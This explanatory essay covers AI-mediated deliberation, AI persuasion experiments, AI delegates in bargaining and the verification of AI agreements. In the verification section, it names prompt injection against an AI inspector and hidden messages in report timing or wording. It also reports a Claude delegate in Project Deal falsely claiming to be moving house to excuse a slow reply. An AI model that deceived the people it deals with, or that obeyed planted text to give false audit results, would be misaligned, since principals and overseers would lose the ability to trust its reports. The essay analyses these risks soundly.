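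Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Volunteers in eight groups combined these with their own ideas and wrote recommendations, which the firm InnoEngine merged into nine priorities. The first is a shared story to promote the region, and others include childcare, land use and a larger convention centre. The organisers presented the priorities to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, in April 2026, and the county still has to decide which to fund. It is hard to tell how much residents' votes influenced the final list because there were so many steps in between.

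California has gone further in promising to use what people say. Its programme, Engaged California, began with survivors of the 2025 Los Angeles fires. According to Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026), in *California wants to hear from you*, the state invited more than 3,000 residents, who cast 3,977 votes on policy options and chose five main needs. Marino and Weinberg, in *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, count more than 900 participants and say that the resulting plan is "visibly shaping decisions" on buried power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Marino runs the state office behind the programme. Officials might well have chosen these measures after a fire anyway, so the state would need to identify a decision that the consultation changed to show that it made a difference.

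Officials also chose the question. According to a column on democracy.community, the state planned to hold the first consultation on social media rules for young people but switched to the fires a few weeks before the launch. This was a sensible response to a disaster, but it shows that residents can deliberate freely and still have no control over the subject.

In May 2026, California opened a consultation on AI and work to every resident. *Gov. Newsom Launches Engaged California Statewide* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that people would first submit experiences and ideas online, and then a smaller group that reflected the workforce would discuss them live. The final report came out in October. The most popular demands were to hold AI companies accountable for harm, to protect people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and to set rules for where and how AI can be used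 safely. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions". These three demands are broad enough that people who disagree about particular laws could support them all.

### AI that persuades

A language model that can write a statement five people will accept may also be able to persuade five people to accept a statement someone else has chosen. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine, also worked on the most demanding test of AI persuasion so far. The team, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, released it as a preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up.

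Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them:

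| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still finished 4.1 points behind it. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them. Normally it sent nearly 300 words in under a second, which let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

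The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at telling which claims were false. A separate experiment tested whether the effect extended to behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

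When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. The researchers also note that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation outside a paid study.

Both points are less reassuring for public deliberation. A deliberation platform is meant to get people to spend time reading and writing about policy, and a round with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes per question. People then vote straight away, so an effect that fades by the following year could still decide the result. Nobody has shown that a mediator steers people this strongly, and the AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade. But an operator who wanted a particular result could give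 a mediator similar instructions.

### Who trains the mediator

A mediator can also favour one side without arguing for it. In the voting-age example, if the first model never produces the local-elections draft, lowering the age to 16 beats keeping it at 18 by three votes to two. The second model could cause the same result by wrongly predicting that the one person who prefers the local-elections draft would rather lower the age for all elections. The members can vote only on the drafts they see, although a member who notices that a compromise is missing can ask for it in the round of criticism.

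Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in their citizens' assembly. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is some evidence against steering. The test covered nine questions and a mediator not designed to steer, so the result may not apply to other mediators.

The people who train and run the system affect the outcome by deciding whose ratings teach the models what a good statement looks like and by choosing the voting rule. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues describe an earlier version that could weigh everyone equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person, and they note that a designer could deliberately strengthen minority voices. There are good arguments for each rule, but a group should know which one it is using and be able to change it.

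AI suppliers may gain influence even when everyone has equal access to their systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a political contest use the same AI, its developer can tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. The same would apply to towns that used the same AI mediator. PBS reported that in Bowling Green, Google's Jigsaw approached the county's elected leader, Doug Gorman, after he had begun asking local leaders about growth. Nothing suggests that Google wanted a particular outcome there. A consultation on whether to limit AI companies would need more safeguards, such as publishing all the drafts, allowing members to add their own, and running the same opinions through another developer's mediator.

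### Agreement without leverage

Unions in California were getting laws passed while the state was still consulting residents about AI. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that the governor had signed limits on the use of AI to dismiss, overrule and monitor workers. He signed them about two weeks before the consultation's report came out. The governor may have seen some of the residents' answers earlier, so the dates don't prove that the consultation had no influence. But unlike the consultation, the unions had organised members who could vote together and stop work.

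That threat works only while employers and the state need workers, and there are already signs that one state's interests are shifting. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, notes that California's politicians want to be tougher on AI but rely on money from AI stocks to support the state budget. The government is still far from being able to ignore its citizens, but this reliance gives it a reason to be careful about which demands it grants.

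If people had lost their leverage, a mediator could still help them tell a well-meaning government what they wanted. The mediator might also help a faction that wanted to side with them against its rivals. In both cases, people would depend on someone else choosing to act. A government that didn't care could ignore the result or use the consultation to make its own decision look popular.

Online consultation could weaken the organisations that give people leverage. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that technical fixes for democracy can take the politics out of public questions and bypass the organisations that mediate between citizens and the state. If workers gave their views to a state website instead of at a union meeting, they might produce a better statement but have no organisation to call a strike in support of it.

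While its members can still strike, a union could use a mediator to settle which decisions they want humans to keep making, and then bargain for that. Citizens could ask a government to commit, before a consultation begins, to a binding vote on the result. California's governor instead told state agencies to incorporate the findings on AI "to the extent practicable", which lets the agencies decide how much to use.

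## Whether AI helps people find and strike deals

Once a union knows which decisions its members want left to people rather than AI, it still has to get the employer to agree. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties to a dispute would reach an efficient agreement, one where no party could be made better off without making another worse off.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draw up its nurses' rotas, which would save it £50,000 a year. The nurses would rather keep the human manager who does the job now, and between them they would give up £80,000 a year in pay to do so. If they have a legal right to refuse the system, the hospital would have to pay them at least £80,000 a year to accept it. That is more than the system would save, so the manager stays. If the hospital has the right to install the system, the nurses can offer to take £65,000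 a year less in pay, and the hospital does better by accepting. The manager stays whichever side has the legal right, which affects only who pays.

The second bargain leaves each side £15,000 better off. But suppose it costs £35,000 to consult several hundred nurses, negotiate with the hospital and write down the terms. That is more than the combined gain of £30,000, so nobody attempts the bargain, and the AI system takes over the rotas even though the nurses lose more than the hospital saves. If AI delegates could do the same work for £5,000, the bargain would go ahead.

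Economists call these expenses *transaction costs*, meaning the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing agreements. Some transfers of power may happen only because negotiating an alternative is too expensive. Cheaper bargaining could prevent those transfers, but it would not help nurses who had neither a right to refuse nor £65,000 to offer.

### Which costs AI could cut

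Much of the work behind a deal is learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking whether people keep them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect that AI delegates could do all of this very cheaply.

Two parties have to find each other before they can bargain. A firm that would keep people in charge if four competitors did the same may not know which competitors feel that way, and asking them could make it look weak. Forethought imagines AI helpers that read a person's messages and search history, with her permission, and write a private profile of what she wants. The helpers then look for matches and reveal only enough to show whether one is worth exploring. Forethought isn't sure how to build this safely, because companies and states could use widely available profiles for surveillance, while criminals could use completely private ones to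 find accomplices.

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, an AI delegate reads the relevant documents and asks the person it represents about anything it is unsure of. It works out a strategy and consults her again if something important comes up and it can't predict her view. A neutral mediator hears both sides' private information, looks for terms both would like, and proposes them without revealing what it heard. She then receives a proposal and an explanation of why it would be hard to get more. Forethought suggests practising on small matters first, such as an office's temperature.

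Delegates could also hold talks that people wouldn't bother with. People settle partly because their time is scarce, while a delegate uses only computing power. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that a delegate could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and deal with many landlords at once. Delegates could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant might avoid asking about maternity leave because she fears what the employer will infer. If both sides commit their delegates in advance to asking every question the law permits, asking about leave no longer reveals anything about her. A government that wants to know what a rival would accept in return for limits on automated weapons has a similar problem, because asking may suggest that it is behind.

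A delegate has to know what its principal wants, which is harder for some bargains than others. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where dozens of things matter, from schools to commute time. With that many, even small errors about the principal's preferences can lead the delegate to a bad choice. A board deciding which decisions people should keep is much like the house buyer, because it also has many things to weigh.

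Making bargaining easier also creates problems. When anyone can send a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they struggle to pick the right candidate, and platforms may have to charge for messages to limit the number sent. Sellers may respond to AI delegates that compare prices well by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easy, but it largely failed to. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect of AI delegates on people's welfare as an open question.

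It also matters who supplies the delegate. Shahidi and colleagues contrast delegates that people bring to a marketplace with "bowling-shoe" agents, which the marketplace lends them. Borrowed agents are convenient and often work better on the marketplace's platform, but they may steer people towards whatever benefits the platform's owner. A union that used a delegate supplied by the employer would face the same risk.

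### Settling disputes cheaply

Some deals fail because each side fears an expensive dispute later. Suppose two firms are considering a contract that requires a person to make every final hiring decision. The contract doesn't define "decision", so the firms could later disagree about whether a manager complies if she approves her AI system's choices in four seconds each, hundreds of times a day. If settling that dispute would take a year and cost more than either firm gains from the deal, they have little reason to sign.

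Forethought proposes an AI arbitration service that would read a contract before any dispute, check its interpretation with both sides and suggest clearer wording. For example, it might ask these firms how long a manager must spend on each candidate. If a dispute arises, the system gathers documents and records, interviews both sides and simulates a debate between reasonable views of the case. It then gives a ruling with detailed reasons. A party that disagrees can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or more for a human auditor, and can eventually go to court. The system also adds a small penalty when it finds evidence very likely to be fraudulent.

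According to Forethought, language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but their judgement may not be good enough for high-stakes cases. They also can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and nobody can verify that an AI adjudicator is neutral to the standard the full service would need. Neutrality is a particular problem for agreements that limit AI, because the adjudicator might well run on a model from a company the agreement restricts. Courts would also have to recognise the rulings. One of Forethought's suggestions is to give an AI system the same evidence as a human arbitrator and have both reach a verdict, with only the human's binding. This would show how often the two disagree before anyone had to rely on the AI.

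### What private information costs

Even if AI cut all these costs to zero, some deals that would benefit both sides would still fail, because each side knows something the other doesn't and can gain by hiding it.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one buyer and one seller. Neither knows what the item is worth to the other, and their possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade makes sense. As Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, no bargaining procedure can then have all of the following properties:

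- Efficiency: the two trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Incentive compatibility: neither side can expect to gain by misstating its value.
- Individual rationality: neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Budget balance: the seller receives what the buyer pays, and no outsider adds money.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, and both state their values honestly and split the difference, they trade at 0.5 and gain 0.1 each. But if the buyer claims the item is worth only 0.5 to her, she pays 0.45. She would lose the deal only if the seller's value were between 0.5 and 0.6, and she had little to gain from those deals. The seller has the same reason to state too high a value.

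When both sides expect this, they can settle into a pattern where neither gains by changing tactics alone. A buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. In the example, the buyer offers about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained. In general, they trade only if the offer is at least as high as the asking price:

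2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4

The buyer's value therefore has to exceed the seller's by at least a quarter for a trade to happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure achieves a higher average gain unless it forces people to take part or brings in outside money.

Let d be the difference v − c. The probability density of a positive d is 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) over the values of d at which the two trade. If they traded whenever v exceeded c, d would run from 0 to 1 and the average gain would be 1/6. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when d is at least 1/4, and the average gain is 9/64. This is 27/32 of 1/6, so about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the least to gain.

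A faster or more eloquent negotiator doesn't change this result, because the loss comes from each side's reason to mislead the other. An outsider could remove that reason by paying the seller the buyer's stated value and charging the buyer only the seller's, so that each side receives the whole gain from the trade. But the outsider would then lose an amount equal to that gain, which is 0.2 for the pair above and 1/6 on average.

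Aldridge also mistakenly lists giving up truthfulness as a way to keep the other three properties, with posted prices as the example. If the price is fixed at 0.5, the two trade only when the buyer's value is above 0.5 and the seller's is below, and the average gain falls to 1/8. The theorem already covers procedures in which people bluff, as they do in the earlier example.

Markets with many traders lose much less. Preston McAfee published a procedure in 1992 in which the organiser matches the highest-bidding buyers with the lowest-asking sellers and, if necessary, cancels the least valuable trade so that the bids from it can set the price for the others. Aldridge also cites laboratory markets that captured nearly all the possible gains, including one where traders bid at random and were only barred from trading at a loss.

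Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the small number of leading companies and states as a reason to expect agreement. Having few parties does make talks easier to organise, but private information hinders agreement most when two parties have no alternative to each other, as when two governments negotiate over automated weapons. Adding parties helps only if they can replace one another. If all of them have to sign, each can hold out for better terms.

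Forethought accepts that people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and hopes to make such opportunities rare, small or hard to recognise. One reader of the article suggested that if some loss is unavoidable, designers might as well accept it and reward full honesty. Otherwise they would have to break one of the theorem's assumptions, for instance with mind-reading technology. AI delegates that truthfully shared their principals' secrets with each other would come close to mind-reading, but a principal who expected this could lie to her delegate first.

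The discussion produced several partial remedies:

- Bounded rationality: the theorem assumes that people work out the best way to mislead each other. If that is too hard to calculate, they may exploit each other less. This remedy should weaken as AI delegates get better at calculating.
- Repetition: what people reveal in one bargain can affect the next, as it does with credit scores and gossip. That helps a union and an employer who negotiate every year more than two states making a single, irreversible decision about their armed forces.
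- Wider deals: the parties can bargain over more issues at once, or bring in more parties. If a mediator lets each side call only ten of a hundred issues vital, a side that exaggerates one has to give up another.

Nobody in the discussion had a figure for how much of the loss these remedies would recover. One participant mentioned claims that the loss is small in practice. The reader objected that a paper offered in support allowed each side only a few possible values, while real parties' values can fall anywhere in a range.

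### Dividing the gains

Two parties can fail to agree even when they know everything about each other. Commenting on Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author wrote that cooperation usually creates a bargaining problem with "no clearly correct way to split the proceeds".

The uneven version of the two-firm game, where a joint handover earns firm A 4 points and firm B half a point instead of 3 each, shows the difficulty. Any payment from B to A between 1 and 2.5 points would leave both better off with an agreement, and there are several reasonable ways to choose it:

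| Principle | B pays A | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end with the same amount | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both gain the same amount from the agreement | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| Both keep their share of what they would have earned without it | 2.33 | 5.33 | 0.67 |

A would refuse the first, because it can earn 4 by competing. But B can argue that it is being asked to pay A not to do something harmful, and A can reply that it is giving up a profitable plan. If each insists on the principle that favors it, they compete and lose the 1.5 points that an agreement would have added to their combined total.

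The repeated dealings that Davidson counts on can sustain any payment between 1 and 2.5, so the firms need another way to choose one.

Aligned delegates would not settle the matter either, because A's would push for 2.5 and B's would push for 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning AI systems isn't enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the systems. It argues that developers are better placed to solve it, for example by building separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid damaging conflict.

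An AI mediator could help by proposing a single payment. Both firms prefer any payment between 1 and 2.5 to no agreement, so they might accept the proposal just to end the argument. But whoever designed the mediator would then be choosing between 1.75 and 2.33, so each firm would have a reason to fight over the design.

### What happened when AI delegates bargained

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers each received a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how to bargain. The models then wrote listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language without consulting the volunteers.

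Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets would be honored, and the participants didn't know which market it was until they had completed a survey. The delegates in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

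People with the stronger model did better:

| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Fairness rating (4 means fair to both sides) | 4.05, against 4.06 |

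Half the items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. In one case, a seller's delegate sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. Telling a delegate to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

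Anthropic describes some errors but gives no error rate. One delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another excused a slow reply by claiming to have been busy moving into a new home.

The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and the company was testing its own product, so the trial can't show how delegates would behave in a hostile negotiation. It still gives a union reason for caution, because if the employer had a better delegate, the union could accept worse terms and consider them fair. The union might detect this by running the same negotiation several times with different models, as Anthropic did, but not by asking members whether they were satisfied.

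*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI delegates in a simulated market with invented customers and businesses. Some delegates represented customers looking for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, and others represented the businesses. They could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. The best models came close to the best possible outcome, but only under ideal search conditions, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A delegate that takes the first offer gains little from being able to consult a thousand businesses. These results date from October 2025, and newer models may favour the first proposal less.

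This preference could also start a race. If delegates reward speed, every business has to spend money on answering faster, although all of them would be better off if none did. Aldridge describes the same prisoner's dilemma among share traders, who pay to act microseconds before their rivals. One remedy is to collect orders that arrive within a short interval and treat them as simultaneous, so that traders compete on price. A marketplace could likewise make delegates wait and compare several proposals together. But waiting has drawbacks. When Taiwan's stock exchange stopped grouping orders this way in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate.

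In both experiments, the delegates had little reason to fear that the other side would break a deal. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project, funded by the British research agency, that studied whether AI agents that don't trust each other can design the rules for their dealings, agree on them and follow them. Rival states negotiating over automated weapons would need delegates that could do all of this, and each state would also want proof that the other was keeping its promises.

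## Whether AI helps people check that a deal is kept

If two rival states promise to keep human officers in charge of their weapons, each will want evidence that the other is doing so. *Verification* means checking that every party is keeping an agreement, using evidence the others can trust. AI could make these checks cheaper, and governments might let it read records that they would not show a foreign official. The checks need to be better when a party has more to gain by cheating.

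### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state would gain g by secretly breaking a pact. The others detect the violation with probability p, and if they do, they impose a penalty F. A state that cheats can expect g − pF, while one that complies gets 0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

pF ≥ g

Under the *compliance condition*, the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least the gain from breaking the agreement. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must be at least 10/40, or 25 per cent. With a penalty of 20 it must be at least 50 per cent, and with a penalty below 10 even certain detection would not be enough. The condition assumes that somebody can and will impose the penalty. It also treats the gain as fixed, although secret uses of AI may become more valuable as AI improves.

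This calculation assumes that the state keeps its gain even if it is caught. If inspectors find the violation early enough to take the gain away, the state expects (1 − p)g − pF, and the chance of detection only has to reach g/(g + F), which is 20 per cent here, to deter cheating.

False alarms raise the share of cheats that inspectors must catch. If honest states face the same penalty with probability q because of mistakes, complying is worth −qF instead of 0, and the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ g. With false alarms 10 per cent of the time, inspectors have to catch 35 per cent of cheats. An honest state would also expect to lose 4 points by signing, so it might stay out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya warns that a cheat who can blame a malfunction has less to fear, but that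 a pact that treats every technical fault as a violation will soon collapse.

Inspectors don't have to check everything, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to stay hidden every time, as Cankaya points out. If inspectors check a random 1 per cent of a data centre's computing jobs, they have a 25 per cent chance of seeing at least one job from a violation that takes 29 jobs (1 − 0.99^29), and a 95 per cent chance if it takes 300. This works only if inspectors can recognise a forbidden job and the sample comes from all the jobs.

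### An inspector that forgets

States and firms resist inspection partly because inspectors learn things. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem in selling information: a buyer wants to see it before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) observes that the buyer can't "unknow" what she has seen, whereas an AI system can if its operator deletes its memory. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) tested this in a simulated marketplace, where AI agents could read information before deciding whether to buy it, then forget it. Letting them inspect it first led to better results.

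An AI inspector for a pact would work in much the same way. The parties would agree on the questions. The inspector would then read one party's confidential records, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and answer only the agreed questions. Afterward, its operator would delete the data. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without making states or firms reveal their secrets.

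*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype of an inspector. It is designed to run in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner can't look into and that can prove which program it is running. The inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the information it can reveal at 80 bits. That is far too little to copy an AI model but could be enough to reveal whether a particular weapon works, so the inspected party needs a say in the questions.

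Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 published computer science papers and their code. Two of the questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. The system answered yes in 37 of 42 cases, and its other five answers looked correct to a human reader. In one of those five cases, another AI tool found that the source files were empty shells. When Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the system answered no all 42 times.

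It was much less consistent on three questions that required more judgement, such as whether an average programmer would consider the code good enough for commercial use. Its answers should have been the same whichever paper it received, but 18 of 63 changed between the two runs. Rowstron reports less than 20 per cent, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. The test showed less about the inspector's secrecy than about its judgement, because Rowstron only emulated the secure hardware and the inspector sent what it read to an outside company's model.

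*Auditor in a box*, an open-source project, runs in real secure hardware. Both parties sign a plan that fixes what data go in, what the model does with them and what comes out. If the model wrongly accuses someone, the accused can submit more evidence. A public ledger lists failed appeals, so others can see if a party kept resubmitting until it passed.

Each step still requires somebody to trust something:

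| What the parties must trust | How it could fail | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The records are complete | The inspected party hands over one project's files and leaves out another's | Let the inspector query the data centre directly, and send people to look for other projects |
| The model judges correctly | Text planted in the files instructs it to report that all is well | Keep a signed record of everything it reads |
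| The hardware is sealed | A manufacturer or a spy agency has a way in | Use guards and machines from several makers |
| The report contains only the agreed answer | The timing or wording carries a hidden message | Allow only fixed answers, sent at fixed times |
| The data are gone afterwards | A copy survives | Wipe the memory and never let the data leave the site |

Completeness is the hardest of these to establish. An inspector can show that the records it saw contain no violation, but it can't rule out violations in records it never received. *Auditor in a box* therefore relies on a human auditor with wide access, who returns regularly to look for activity outside the automated checks. The signed record in the second row is also weaker than it sounds, because in Rowstron's design the inspected party holds the full version. The other side might learn of the trick only if a court or a treaty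 body could demand that version.

Cryptography may eventually remove some of the need for sealed hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. Rowstron considers such proofs a poor fit for loose questions about what code does. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores whether they could be extended to conclusions that take expert judgement. An employer could then, for example, confirm that medical records support a physician's assessment without seeing the records.

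### Counting chips and checking what they do

Most detailed plans for checking a deal concern limits on developing and running large AI systems, because these need thousands of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the work into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares is what the state claims it is, and that the state isn't doing any more in secret.

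The first part resembles auditing a company's accounts. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares jobs that used 7 million, and inspectors rerun a random sample of them and get matching results. The 200,000 unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million. But five such data centres would have a million unexplained chip-hours between them, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it is becoming easier to train one model across separate sites. Rerunning the jobs also requires computers that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

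The two reports describe several methods, which differ in how soon they could start:

| Method | Readiness | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start at once, given access | Inspectors see only the sites they know about |
| Registers follow new chips from the factory | Feasible, because few firms make them | Somebody has to find the chips already sold |
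| Security features in the chips report what they do | Some are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them | Older chips may need replacing, and buyers may not trust the maker |
| Devices record the traffic between chips | Could fit existing chips after more development | Nobody has solved how to confirm a declared job from the traffic |
| Sensors measure power use | Could fit existing chips after more development | A state can disguise one kind of job as another |
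| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Could start soon | They depend on how loyal the staff are to the cheat |

Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also favour a fairly simple restriction, in which inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. A group could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

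Power sensors are one example of how much basic work remains. Training uses a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulations and financial modelling, so power monitoring can raise false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often this happens, and without that figure nobody can estimate q in the compliance condition. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has begun to collect the necessary data by measuring the current that an Nvidia chip draws, including when someone hides training inside a job declared as ordinary use.

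Most cost estimates are goals. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but his design exists only on paper. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that early investment would reduce costs and security worries, making later agreements more likely.

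Inspecting known data centres won't reveal forbidden work done elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider finding such work the part of verification most likely to fail. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

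Large sites are easier to find. A facility with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think investigators could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

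Whether a hidden site of AI chips would ruin an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the reviewed proposals would cap the computation used to train a model at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. If an H100 chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would exceed the lowest cap in a month but need about 80 years to exceed the highest. A site with 100,000 would exceed the highest in under ten months. As training methods improve, the same capability takes less computation, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap and looking for smaller sites.

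Whistleblowers could expose a site that satellites cannot detect, but the automation that an agreement is meant to limit also reduces the number of people who could report it. If a secret project employs 300 people and each independently has a one in 200 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. If AI takes over most of the work and only 30 people remain, the chance falls to 14 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed in the first example.

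### Whether people still decide

A treaty on chips would not stop a firm or ministry from handing its decisions to AI systems it is allowed to run. To check that people there still hold authority, inspectors would have to find out whether a person could have decided differently. The chips do the same work whether an official studies a recommendation for an hour or signs it unread. Cankaya wants to record every computing job in enough detail to detect an approved model doing something forbidden, but those records would be identical whether or not the official read the recommendation.

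Official titles are no better as evidence. A reply to Davidson in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, apparently by Kulveit, gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors began collecting customs duties in about the 13th century, when the king had a real say in setting the duties and could spend the money. The authority still works in the king's name, but he now has little say in the duties or the spending, so an inspector who looked only at the name would miss the change.

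Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later drove out James II. If AI systems took power through similar open conflict, people would notice without inspectors. But later kings gave up most of their remaining power without a fight, and a ministry that slowly stopped overruling its software would lose power in much the same way.

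Inspectors could learn more by testing what people do. The simplest measure is how often managers reject the AI's recommendations, but a low rate could mean that the managers don't read the recommendations or that the recommendations are good. Inspectors could secretly insert bad recommendations and count how many the managers catch. This would expose a manager who signs everything, but not one who reads carefully and knows she will lose her job if she objects.

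A stronger test would be to switch the AI off for a week and see whether the staff can do the work. This comes closest to testing for a transfer of power, because it shows whether people can still take the decisions back. If the firm knew the date, though, it could bring in temporary staff to pass. The firm would also have to keep paying skilled people it rarely needs. Cheating would save it that money, so the compliance condition becomes harder to meet.

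An AI inspector could help by reading the messages and minutes behind thousands of decisions without revealing them to a competitor. But whether a manager really decides is much closer to the questions on which Rowstron's system changed its answers than to the ones it got right. With a gain of 10 from cheating and a penalty of 40, an inspector that wrongly accused one honest firm in five would have to catch 45 per cent of cheats to satisfy the condition. Each honest firm would expect to lose 8 points, compared with the 10 it could gain by cheating. Some of the evidence may not exist, because an official who is afraid to refuse a recommendation is unlikely to record that fear.

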